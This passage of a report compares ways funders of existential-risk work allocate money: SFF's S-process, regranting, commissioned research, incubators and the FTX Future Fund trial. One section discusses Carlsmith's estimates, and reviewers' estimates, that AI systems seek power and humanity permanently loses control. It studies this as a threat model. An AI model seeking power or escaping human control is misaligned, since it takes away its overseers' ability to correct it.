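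A grant also needed little agreement among the tracks. Of the 88 recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists, 30 were funded by only one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, received $1.61 million, all but $46,000 of it from the Freedom Track and none from the Synthetic Mean. FAR AI, another safety research group, got most of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean.

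SFF gives two totals for the round, $34.33 million and $34.92 million. The lower is the amount the round recommended. The higher also includes $0.59 million that seven applicants had already received in quick advance grants, beyond what the round later recommended for them. Either total may overstate what SFF finally paid, because about $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which applicants could collect only by raising money elsewhere.

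Because the curves extend beyond the money available, SFF could also work out how it would have allocated a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) simulates the results of adding $5 million and $15 million to help other donors, who would learn much less from a panel's yes-or-no votes. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, would receive $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger, while Manifold for Charity would go only from $580,000 to $780,000. Recommenders apparently thought Manifold's needs were more urgent but could be met with less money, although SFF also changed how it weighted the Recommenders after the first $5 million.

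### Speculation Grants

Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant, an advance grant from a Speculator, to enter a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round. They use one form to apply for both the grant and the round. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that any Speculator can approve a request alone, in principle within a week. Recommenders can admit an application without a Speculation Grant, but they rarely do.

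If the round later recommends more than the advance, SFF pays the difference. An applicant with a $50,000 advance and an $80,000 recommendation receives another $30,000. If the recommendation is $20,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000.

SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget according to how the next round values their grants. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 to allocate and gives $50,000 to an institute. The Recommenders later judge this grant to be as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar did as much good as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside three times the combined value of all the Speculators' grants to replenish their budgets, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. Had the Recommenders valued the grant at $10,000, her budget would have become $180,000. If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF leaves her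 own scores out.

This rewards Speculators for predicting what Recommenders will like, which somewhat weakens the S-process's protection of unusual projects. Alice may back a project she expects Recommenders to undervalue, but she'll have less to give next time. Speculators can also seek out applicants. When the programme was new, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had $200,000 to direct and advertised for applicants in a blog post, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022), which might have reached readers who had never heard of SFF.

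### Other funds that use the S-process

In 2023 Lightspeed Grants ran a similar process alongside SFF's, with different Recommenders and a promise of answers within 60 days. Applicants who couldn't wait that long could ask for "venture grants", which SFF's Speculators paid for from their budgets. Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes. Lightspeed settled its grants first so that SFF could take them into account and avoid overfunding anyone. It recommended $9.62 million in grants, slightly more than SFF's round, with some as small as $1,000.

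Oliver Habryka, who managed LTFF grants and helped design Speculation Grants, opened the platform Lightcone Commons in 2026. Any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join and choose which evaluators to follow. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightcone Commons expected to handle about $20 million in its first round and hoped to hold another every three months. It charges a 3 percent fee and pays evaluators 2 percent of what they recommend. Habryka also plans to let applicants into a round without a Speculation Grant, according to a passage quoted in comments on the platform's announcement.

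LTFF's managers planned to send much of the fund's remaining money through the platform, and they transferred almost every application that the applicant had agreed to share. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi calls the idea excellent and urgently needed. He has taken part in SFF four times and is one of the new platform's evaluators, so he has a stake in its success.

### Theme rounds in 2026

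For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept its three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement, which includes technology to increase intelligence. SFF set aside $2 million to $4 million for each theme and $14 million to $28 million for the main round, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applicants to a themed round fill in an extra form for that theme. SFF still requires applicants to win a Speculation Grant, as it did in 2025.

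A theme round restricts how money can be spent far more than a track does. Each theme round has its own budget and its own Recommenders, whom SFF picks for their knowledge of the subject and who see only that theme's applications. The climate round's Recommenders can't spend its money on AI, whereas the Freedom Track's Recommenders were free to spend theirs on it. A Speculator can also move an application from the main round to a theme round where it seems to have a better chance. This may help proposals that a general panel could not judge, although Speculators do not specialise by theme.

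The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it wants to support work that its earlier rounds may have passed over, so Tallinn and the organisers are now choosing some topics in advance. The climate round is still open to anything from carbon capture to policy advocacy. The self-enhancement round is closer to a request for proposals, because its organisers want technical research on the technologies and philosophical research on how people should use them. SFF expected to announce the results of all three rounds by the end of November 2026.

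Under the original plan, the themes would have received about 30 percent of the year's money. The main round then grew to $63.13 million, so even if all three theme rounds spend their full budgets, their share will be about 16 percent.

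## How do funders commission or start work themselves?

An open call brings in no work on a question if nobody applies to study it. Researchers may not have thought of the question, may be busy with other work, or may assume that no funder would pay for it. A funder that still wants an answer can give the question to its own staff or pay an outside organisation to study it. If a single study would not be enough, the funder can plan a new organisation and look for someone to run it.

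### The case against waiting for proposals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, would have preferred to wait for proposals. In GiveWell's *Challenges of passive funding* (2013), he gave two reasons for funders to be as passive as they can. He thought a good organisation usually knows its field better than its funder, and he expected a project to go better when the people running it believed in the plan than when they were carrying out a funder's wishes.

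His team had thought of asking large charities and foundations for their best unfunded projects. Some charities, such as the vaccine alliance GAVI, said they needed unrestricted money instead. Others, such as the Micronutrient Initiative, listed many broad possibilities and asked the team which ones it liked. None of the charities had a detailed plan ready, because large charities wrote such plans for, and often with, a particular funder. Foundations had detailed plans, but it was often unclear whether these needed more money.

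Karnofsky thought the cause was how nonprofits are funded. A business can raise money from investors, but its customers eventually decide whether it survives. Funders both provide a nonprofit's starting capital and judge its results, so people tend to develop the ideas they expect funders to like. For example, a professor who had read GiveWell's post on meta-research, the study of how research is done, asked whether GiveWell would like a proposal for a new organisation in that area. He had long wanted to write one but had known of no funder likely to be interested, so a search for finished proposals would have missed him.

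This evidence comes mostly from large global health charities, and Karnofsky could not publish many of his conversations with other funders. It also supports a less active approach than commissioning. The professor came forward because a funder had published its interests, as funders also do when they issue a request for proposals. Karnofsky still wanted to be as passive as possible, but he no longer took a lack of ready projects as a sign that a field had enough money.

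The Gates Foundation went much further, helping to create GAVI and several other organisations to which it then made large grants. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that the foundation's campaign for small schools had taken up time and energy that school districts could have spent on something useful. She argued that a failed charitable idea can leave the people it was meant to help worse off, whereas a failed business idea hurts its investors. Karnofsky accepted that active funding was dangerous but did not want to give up opportunities like GAVI. He noted that passive funders can also do harm by backing an overconfident organisation.

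Hazell's account of Coefficient Giving is the fullest description of active grantmaking in existential-risk research. Before they can start a project, grantmakers need a view on which threats matter most, who is working on them, what is holding those people back and which gaps nobody is filling. They form these views by reading and by talking to researchers, founders and other funders. According to Hazell, spending even a week or so on an area the team had noticed but never properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities. Coefficient Giving paused its AI governance RFP partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking.

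Hazell offers less evidence on how well this works. The best-known success he cites is MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy first supported with $250,000 in 2019. That was an early and apparently very good bet, but students had thought of MATS themselves and were already working on it as a side project. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. He also admits that active grantmaking is often poorly defined, so anyone who isn't a strong self-starter can waste a lot of time on it.

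### Research by a funder's own staff

A funder that wants to answer a question for its own planning can assign it to an employee, as Open Philanthropy did in its Worldview Investigations project. One question was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe because AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend. The answer could affect how much a funder spends on AI compared with pandemics or nuclear war.

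Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated in his 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 was about 5 percent. He stressed that this was his own rough and unstable view, not the institution's. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied the six probabilities.

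Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to twelve of the reviews and includes Carlsmith's responses to points in some of them. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an anonymous academic computer scientist. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to have their review published in that form. Carlsmith does not say whether Open Philanthropy paid any of the reviewers.

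The reviewers gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps, so readers can see where each disagreed with him. Ben Garfinkel put the overall risk at 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He expected advanced AI to take longer, and he thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002 percent, 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reviews laughed at that number and recommended practice in estimating probabilities. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are not wrong in principle, but also found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

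Other reviewers thought the method made the risk look too small. Nate Soares objected to treating catastrophe as the result of a single series of events that all have to happen, because blocking one route to disaster does not make people safe if there are many others. Eli Lifland, whose review Carlsmith added in 2022, thought the report should have asked what it would take to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. He thought that asking only how catastrophe might happen could bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and the readers towards low estimates of the risk.

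These two objections are to the question itself, and a team paid to answer that question would have been unlikely to challenge it. Reviewers with no stake in the project can challenge it, provided the funder publishes their reviews.

### Paying an outside organisation

Open Philanthropy later funded Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to collect reviews of Carlsmith's report and forecasts on the same question from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The funder had therefore already chosen the question. Good Judgment gave the forecasters a survey almost identical to the earlier reviewers', combined their answers and summarised their comments. Carlsmith added the results to his list of reviews in October 2023.

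The table compares three sets of estimates. Each step assumes that the previous ones have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's report | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 15% | 58% |
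| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| Humanity loses control for good | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 1% |

The superforecasters' six numbers multiply to about 0.2 percent, not 1 percent. This isn't necessarily an error, because each number combines a group's answers, and a group's typical overall estimate can differ from the product of its typical answers on each step.

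The overall figures don't show where the forecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. They were more worried about the first three steps and far less worried about the last three. They thought dangerous AI was quite likely to be built but that people would probably keep or regain control. A funder that took the forecasters' estimates seriously might look harder at how societies contain failures, whereas one that relied on Garfinkel's would ask whether safe systems are really so difficult to build.

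The estimates are this easy to compare only because everyone had to answer in the funder's terms. The 2023 survey kept the six steps that Soares and Lifland had criticised, but added a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages.

The forecasters' answers depended on how the questions were worded. In a separate set of questions, the same forecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40 percent. These answers can be consistent with the 1 percent figure, because they cover a longer period and a different kind of AI. But a funder that had bought only one of the two surveys could have judged the danger quite differently depending on which one it bought.

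Carlsmith wrote that the forecasts had changed his view only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions decades away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He had raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent about a year after the report, before the forecasters were asked, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his work. His reasons may be good, but an author is badly placed to judge criticism of his own report. A funder that pays for outside reviews would do well to have another staff member decide what they imply for its grants.

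### Planning an organisation and finding a founder

Some gaps need an organisation that will keep working on a problem for years. Hazell describes how a grantmaker can write a proposal for a new organisation to work on a neglected part of a problem, then pitch it to several possible founders. The practice is older than AI safety. A Gates Foundation officer told Karnofsky that a programme officer at another foundation had recruited most of the team for an anti-tobacco organisation.

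Suppose a grantmaker decides that someone should keep plans ready for feeding a region after a nuclear war. She writes down what a new centre would do in its first two years and what it would cost. Then she lists the people she knows who might run it and calls them. Most have good jobs, so she has to convince them that the problem matters more than what they do now. Because she calls only people she knows, she will miss the best candidate if he is an agronomist she has never met.

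A grantmaker may later have to reject someone she encouraged to apply. Suppose the agronomist she does know likes the idea and spends several weeks on an application, but referees then tell her that he has never managed anyone and handles conflict badly. People who answer an open call know they are competing and decide for themselves whether to take the risk, whereas he had reason to think the funder had already chosen him.

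The grantmaker could call a candidate's references before she pitches, but a discreet check will reveal less than a full evaluation. She could also pay candidates for their time and tell them she has not yet decided. The worst response would be to approve a weak founder to avoid embarrassing them both.

### Three jobs in one application

According to one argument from July 2026, many of the problems with both open calls and founder searches arise because funders combine three jobs. These are field strategy, which means working out what a field lacks; project design, which means turning that gap into a plan with a budget; and matching the plan to a person who can carry it out. In an open application, one person has to diagnose the gap, design the project and nominate themselves to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all three at once.

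Few people can both identify what a field lacks and run a project to provide it. Those who best understand the gaps often hold senior positions they won't leave, and they may have no talent for running a project. A retired official might know that no ministry has a plan for rationing grain after a nuclear war, while an agronomist who could write one has never heard of the problem. Neither would send a convincing application alone. If funders published finished plans and invited people to carry them out, a grantmaker would only need to judge whether an applicant could run the project.

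A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that people who evaluate proposals already think about strategy, and that making grants is a fairly good way to test it. Strategists who never see the results of their plans could repeat the same mistakes for years. Even a long strategy document probably leaves out some of what its author knows, so a grantmaker who relies on it alone may choose badly. These are reasons for the same people to do some strategy and some grantmaking, but they don't show that every applicant should have to do both.

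### The Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, runs a programme called The Launch Sequence for people who have ideas but don't want to carry them out themselves. In 2025 IFP invited experts to write 16 proposals for preparing the United States for advanced AI, and in January 2026 it opened the programme to anyone. Only part of the programme concerns existential risk. Its subjects include defences against engineered pandemics and ways to detect AI systems that humans no longer control, but also faster drug trials.

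An author starts with a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains the problem, why the market won't solve it in time and what someone should build. If IFP likes the pitch, it asks for an outline. If the outline is promising, IFP staff help the author turn it into a plan of up to 2,000 words, with comments from outside experts. IFP expects to publish the plan 8 to 14 weeks after accepting the pitch. It then introduces the author to funders and, if necessary, helps find someone to lead the project.

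IFP pays authors $10,000 when it publishes their plan. Someone who has an idea but no time to develop it can submit the pitch alone and receive $1,000 if IFP publishes another author's plan based on it. IFP pays this only if it judges that the idea was new to it. The difference in payment makes sense if good ideas are common and good plans are rare. If new ideas are scarcer, $1,000 is very little for one that could lead to a large new organisation.

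IFP says that one proposal from the 2025 set has already inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation, and that another led to a philanthropic fund to buy technical documents from drug companies. A third author won grants to explore founding a nonprofit that would remove a common type of security flaw from widely used software. Several others were developing their own proposals at the organisations where they worked. IFP lists no founder whom it recruited to run somebody else's plan, so these results are better evidence that it can get attention for ideas than that ideas and founders can come from different people. IFP says it is especially interested in authors who might carry out their own proposals. It was still advertising the call in September 2026, according to IFP's *The Launch Sequence*.

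### Do people work better on their own ideas?

IFP's preference reflects the main objection to separating plans from the people who carry them out, which Karnofsky raised in 2013. People may work harder and more intelligently on a project they thought of themselves. They know why each part is there, so they can tell what to change when something goes wrong. A hired founder may keep to a failing plan because the funder likes it.

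Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator once called Charity Entrepreneurship, is an obvious counterexample to the objection about ownership. Its staff research ideas for new charities, and it then pairs each idea with founders who did not think of it. A grantmaker who raised the objection acknowledged that this seems to work very well. Founders can come to care deeply about a problem that somebody else showed them. Newcomers may work with more confidence on an idea from someone with long experience, because they don't have to wonder whether it was worth pursuing.

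How far this applies to existential-risk research is uncertain. Ambitious Impact works largely on global health and animal welfare, where a founder can often copy something that has succeeded elsewhere and measure the results within a few years. A plan for preventing the theft of an AI model has no such record, so its founder will probably have to rewrite much of it, which makes ownership of the idea more important.

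### Atlas Computing

Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit, is trying to have strategists design new organisations while leaving founders much of the planning. It began in October 2023 with a different purpose, to support a research programme on AI safety. It announced at the time that it had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. By late 2025 it was publishing a list of organisations it thought someone should create. In *Atlas Computing updates*, its chief executive, Miyazono (2025), described it as "between think tanks and incubators".

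Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist*, a job description, sets out a role planning new organisations. Atlas wanted to hire three to seven strategists at about $140,000 to $200,000 a year, each of whom would write at least two plans in their first six months. A plan has to explain how advances in AI create a specific risk and what the organisation would do about it. It also has to identify likely funders, their criteria and the skills a founder would need. The strategist then works with a recruiter to approach possible founders and introduces one of them to funders.

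Atlas also calls for two kinds of outside confirmation before anyone commits to an organisation. Experts must confirm that the solution is plausible, and the people whose decisions it is supposed to influence must confirm that the plan would be enough to change what they do. For the grain-rationing plan, that would mean asking agronomists whether the plan could work and the ministry whether it would use it. A ministry official who says yes in an interview might still ignore the finished plan, but finding out early that the ministry would not use it would save a lot of money.

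Atlas Computing recruits founders separately. Its July 2026 advertisement, *Incubated Founder*, offers $150,000 to $250,000 a year to specialists who take one problem "from a rough direction to a fundable plan" over six months to two years. The first group is to work on securing AI systems against theft and tampering. Atlas discourages people who already have their answer and mainly want money, and people who want to be handed a clear roadmap. Founders therefore receive a problem and some early thinking, but do much of the project design themselves. This makes the separation of jobs less neat, but it gives Atlas founders who know and believe in their plans.

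The salary also reduces the harm to people whom a funder recruits and then rejects. Atlas hopes that each founder will leave with an initial grant of around $10 million from a funder such as Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't promise funding. If no project suits both sides, Atlas offers to help the founder find another job. The founder will have spent up to two years away from another career, but with pay, whereas an applicant whom a grantmaker recruits informally may get nothing for several weeks of work.

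Atlas has yet to show that the approach works. Miyazono (2026) reported in *Atlas Computing updates* that in February 2026 it had a list of about 20 problems in cybersecurity alone, but was still recruiting strategists and raising money for the plan. He also wrote that many grantmakers lament the lack of organisations with the skills and contacts to solve the most important problems. Atlas depends on those grantmakers to pay its strategists and founders, and then to fund whatever they design.

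## What did one funder learn from running the modes side by side?

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund ran an open call, a regranting programme and staff-led grantmaking at the same time, and about four months later its staff published their view of each. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if it found enough good projects. It started with a team of four and no programme officers for particular subjects.

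Such a small team needed ways of making grants that took little of its own time. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said in *Announcing the Future Fund* that their main goal for the year was to test such methods decisively. If the open call and regranting failed, they would probably take more of a lead in starting projects themselves.

### How the three modes worked

The open call ran from February 28 to March 21. The fund published its areas of interest and a long list of projects it hoped someone would start, but applicants could also propose their own, so the call was a cross between an RFP and an open application. Applicants could ask for any amount. The fund promoted the call on Twitter and aimed to decide most applications within 14 days. According to Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, two people reviewed each application,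 and at least two more experts read most of those the fund supported.

The fund began regranting with a pilot group of about 20 people and expanded the group to more than 100 in early April. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. At least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial, after which unspent budgets would lapse.

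Regrantors found the projects and dealt with the grantees. The fund's staff screened each grant for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and then arranged payment. The fund paid regrantors according to the number and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the same projects. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) warned that the fund was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

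The fund chose participants partly at random. Beckstead said this made the programme fairer and lowered the stakes of selection, and it also let the fund try several versions of the programme. The fund kept the regrantors' names private. Commenters defended this, saying applicants would otherwise flood the regrantors with requests, but it meant that a researcher outside the regrantors' networks had no way to approach them. Manifund, which later adopted the fund's regranting model, publishes each regrantor's name and reasons.

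The staff-led grants went to projects that the fund's employees found and liked. Most of the largest grants supported organisations with plans of their own, so they were closer to invited support than to commissioned work. The fund also wanted to recruit founders for its own project ideas, and thought this might become its main activity for the year. By June it had only started planning and recruiting for one such start-up, so the trial produced no results for commissioned work.

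### Where the money went

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gives the open call's total as $26 million in one place and $27 million in another. The average below uses the higher figure.

| | Open call | Regranting | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 69 | 168 | 25 |
| Total | $26–27 million | $31 million | $73 million |
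| Average | $0.39 million | $0.18 million | $2.9 million |
| Under $50,000 | 6 | 110 | 3 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 49 | 47 | 6 |
| $500,000 or more | 14 | 11 | 16 |

A few large grants raise the averages. Eleven regrants account for $23 million of the $31 million regranted, and the other 157 averaged just over $50,000. Two staff-led grants, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, make up 40 percent of the staff-led total. Longview used its $15 million to make grants of its own, including some on nuclear weapons policy. Counting that money as regranting would bring the totals much closer, to $46 million for regranting and $58 million for staff-led grants.

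Much of the $132 million went to things other than research on existential risk. The largest area by value was effective altruism itself, at $34 million, followed by biological risks and recovery from catastrophe at $30 million and AI at $20 million. The grants funded salaries for AI safety researchers, but also a vaccine company, a blog prize and a retired official's memoir.

### How applications fared in the open call

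More than 1,700 people and organisations applied, and the fund accepted 4 percent, making 69 grants. Staff quickly rejected the large majority of applications, which had little to do with the fund's goals. The first reviewers scored 43 percent of applications at least 4 out of 10, and the fund supported 9 percent of these, or about 66 (1,700 × 0.43 × 0.09). They scored 20 percent at least 6, and the fund supported 18 percent of these, or about 61 (1,700 × 0.20 × 0.18). As a rough estimate, then, 61 of the 69 grants went to applications that scored at least 6, five to those that scored at least 4 but below 6, and three to those that scored below 4.

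| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 |
| At least 4 but under 6 | about 390 | 5 to 8 |
| Under 4 | about 970 | 0 to 3 |

The published percentages are rounded, so the top group could have received from about 58 to 65 grants. Even at the low end, most of the grants came from the top fifth of applications. If staff had read only the applications scoring at least 6, they would have missed between 4 and 11 grants.

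Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they spent a lot of their time debating borderline cases, but they didn't say which scores they counted as borderline. If they meant the 390 applications in the middle group, those debates led to very few grants. If they meant weaker applications in the top group, they were choosing about 61 out of 340, and we can't tell from the figures whether they spent too long on it. The scores are also little help in judging whether the first reviewers were right, because the fund published nothing on how the rejected projects turned out.

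Staff decided most applications within about two weeks. About 12 percent, or around 200, took longer because they were complicated, arrived close to the deadline, asked for a lot of money or dealt with unfamiliar fields. A month after the deadline, about 30 were still undecided, and by May 10 the fund had answered 99 percent.

It kept to this schedule partly by giving almost no feedback. Beckstead argued that explaining more than 1,600 rejections would take too much time from other work, and that a few angry applicants might use badly worded comments against the fund. A commenter who had interviewed programmers for Triplebyte described a faster method. Interviewers there ticked boxes for common weaknesses, and each box added a prewritten paragraph to the candidate's email. He estimated that this took 30 seconds per candidate, or about 14 hours for 1,631 rejected applications, plus the time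 to write the paragraphs and have a lawyer check them. Beckstead said he found the model interesting and would reconsider before another call.

### What the fund expected and what it found

The open call reached fewer outsiders than the fund had hoped. The fund had wanted technology founders it did not yet know, who had read about existential risk, to start new projects. Most of the applications it liked came from people already working on its subjects or from the effective altruism community, though some of these people proposed large projects that the fund would not otherwise have considered.

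Staff complained that many proposals were vague, and said they would rather have seen a first draft or prototype than an abstract description. Other applicants had forced their projects to fit one of the fund's areas of interest, which resembled the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 call. The fund had also asked for projects that could grow to an enormous size. It wanted them to start small and expand once they had shown results, but it got requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset.

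The call did better in biosecurity, where it produced 16 of the fund's 30 grants on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, worth $12 million of the $30 million. One grant of $1.2 million went to SecureBio, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on early warning of pandemics. Another, of $140,000, funded research on whether electromagnetic radiation can inactivate viruses. In AI, the call produced 15 of 76 grants and regrantors made 60. The call's most notable AI grant was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for research on making AI systems share human aims.

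The fund was most enthusiastic about regranting. It thought it would not have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. For example, one regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, on the Biological Weapons Convention, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a job at a law firm. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

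As a check on waste, staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This is a weak check on small grants, because the 110 smallest regrants made up only about 6 percent of the money. Staff could have disliked all of them and still reported 80 percent. The estimate also measures agreement with staff, but one purpose of regranting was to cover their blind spots.

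Staff-led grants turned out much as the fund expected. They were fairly good and took little time for what they achieved, but other funders would probably have paid for most of the best ones, which reduced their counterfactual impact.

The open call took about twice as much staff time as the fund had hoped. Staff believed their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. They also reported that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, even though much of that time went on setup. Since regranting moved slightly more money and made many more grants, it must have taken less than a quarter as much staff time per grant. The fund did not publish the hours behind any of these estimates.

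Staff thought the regrants were about as good as the projects they funded in other ways, so the clearest advantage of regranting was that it saved them time. They still considered the open call a reasonable use of time and money, but had no plans to hold another in the next few months. If they held another, they would spend less time on borderline cases and rely more on regrantors or contractors to review applications.

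### How far to trust the comparison

The modes handled different kinds of grants. The $15 million for Longview equalled 38 average grants from the open call, and it went to an established organisation. Any funder will spend less time per dollar on grants like that, however it finds them. A fairer test would compare grants of similar size for similar work, for example by sending some $100,000 research proposals through regrantors and others through an open call.

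It is also unclear which mode deserves credit for some projects. Beckstead and colleagues listed Manifold Markets, which builds a platform for betting play money on future events, among the interesting applicants to the open call. They also listed a $1 million investment in it as one of the largest regrants.

The estimates of time may leave out most of the people involved. Under the June update, Dominik Peters asked whether the claim about value per unit of time included the regrantors' time, and nobody from the fund replied there. If regrantors spent many hours finding and checking projects, the programme shifted some of the staff's work to them instead of eliminating it, and counting those hours would make regranting look worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that an open call probably takes much more of applicants' time, which would make the open call look worse if it were counted, though he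 didn't think an hour of their time should count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's.

Three weeks was short for the outsiders whom the fund most wanted to reach. One commenter doubted that people with full-time jobs and no ties to effective altruism could develop a fundable idea in that time, and thought the result should barely change anyone's view of whether such people exist. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and had connections to effective altruism, but first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. Academics also had paperwork. Four days before the deadline, an applicant at Berkeley was still asking for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status, which his university's research office needed. We can't tell from the trial whether a call that stayed open for three months would have attracted more outsiders or more applications of the kind staff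 rejected at once.

The fund's staff were also judging three modes they had designed themselves, and in June most of the projects had barely begun. They acknowledged that it was too early to say whether regranting had launched good projects or brought in people who would do useful work. They relied on impressions to compare the modes' value, because they were still developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants.

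Another commenter, Parker Whitfill, suggested ways to get better evidence. The fund could compare projects that scored just above its cut-off with those just below, since the two groups should be similar except that one received money. It could use the random element in choosing regrantors to learn what kind of person makes better grants. Or it could approve some applications at random. Each method would require the fund to follow up on both rejected and funded projects a few years later.

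### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that some researchers at leading universities never received promised grants, while others were trying to return theirs before anyone ordered them to. A Cambridge student dropped out after his funding fell through. Reuters calculated that university projects had received more than $13 million in total, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site.

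Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's grantees who worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism community. It accepted requests from grantees who had never received their money and from those who wanted to set aside what they had received for FTX's creditors. But it had paused most of its own grants in these areas, and it evaluated these grantees' projects alongside its other opportunities. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. It separately listed other support for affected grantees, such as organisations.

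The Future Fund had planned to review the regranting programme systematically in October, once the trial ended, but it appears never to have published a review. The collapse also made it harder for anyone else to review the programme, because a project that stopped after November 2022 may have been a poor choice or may have run out of money. Whitfill's comparison around the cut-off would have the same problem, since some winning projects never received their full grants.

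## How much time does each mode take, and whose?

A grant takes up time in three ways. Researchers spend hours on applications, including the many who get nothing. The funder's staff and reviewers spend hours finding projects, judging them and arranging payment. Weeks or months also pass between a researcher's idea and the money, even when nobody is working on the application. Reducing one kind of time often increases another. If a funder asks 500 applicants for a detailed budget, its staff may have fewer questions later, but most of the 500 will have prepared a budget they never use. If it commissions the work instead, researchers it never approaches spend no time, but its staff have to find people to do the work.

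### Coefficient Giving's AI governance call

Coefficient Giving designed its request for proposals on AI governance to take little of anyone's time. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, and Coefficient Giving advised them to spend no more than an hour on it. It aimed to reply to most people within one week and to everyone within three. Applicants who passed this stage usually then wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours. It aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to investigate the grant. During the investigation, a staff member worked through the plan and budget with the applicant.

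On this timetable, the two forms would take three to seven hours in total. An applicant might wait six weeks, plus the time spent writing, to learn that an investigation would begin, and the call set no target for how long the investigation would last. The estimates also assumed that applicants already knew what they wanted to do, which can take a while to work out. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants to two British research councils and found that they spent 28 percent of their preparation time on background reading, early data analysis and research design.

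Coefficient Giving warned that replies could take longer if an outside adviser was busy or if many EOIs arrived when staff had little time. It saved some staff time by giving no feedback on most EOIs. It also preferred that people seeking less than $200,000 a year try other funders first, because a small grant can take nearly as long to check as a large one.

The funder had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but it closed the call on January 25, 2026, to free staff for active grantmaking. It had not decided when to open another, so a researcher with an idea that February could not know when the three weeks would start.

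Coefficient Giving has not published how long applicants to this call waited, though Hazell recalls that a staff shortage delayed some promising proposals. Applicants to other funders have described waits of three to six months as normal. One waited about five months for SFF to decide on a $90,000 grant, in a year when SFF was changing its process. Earlier rounds had taken two or three months. People who waited a long time are probably more likely to mention it, but funders' targets are still a poor guide to how long applicants will wait.

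### How much time a short first stage saves

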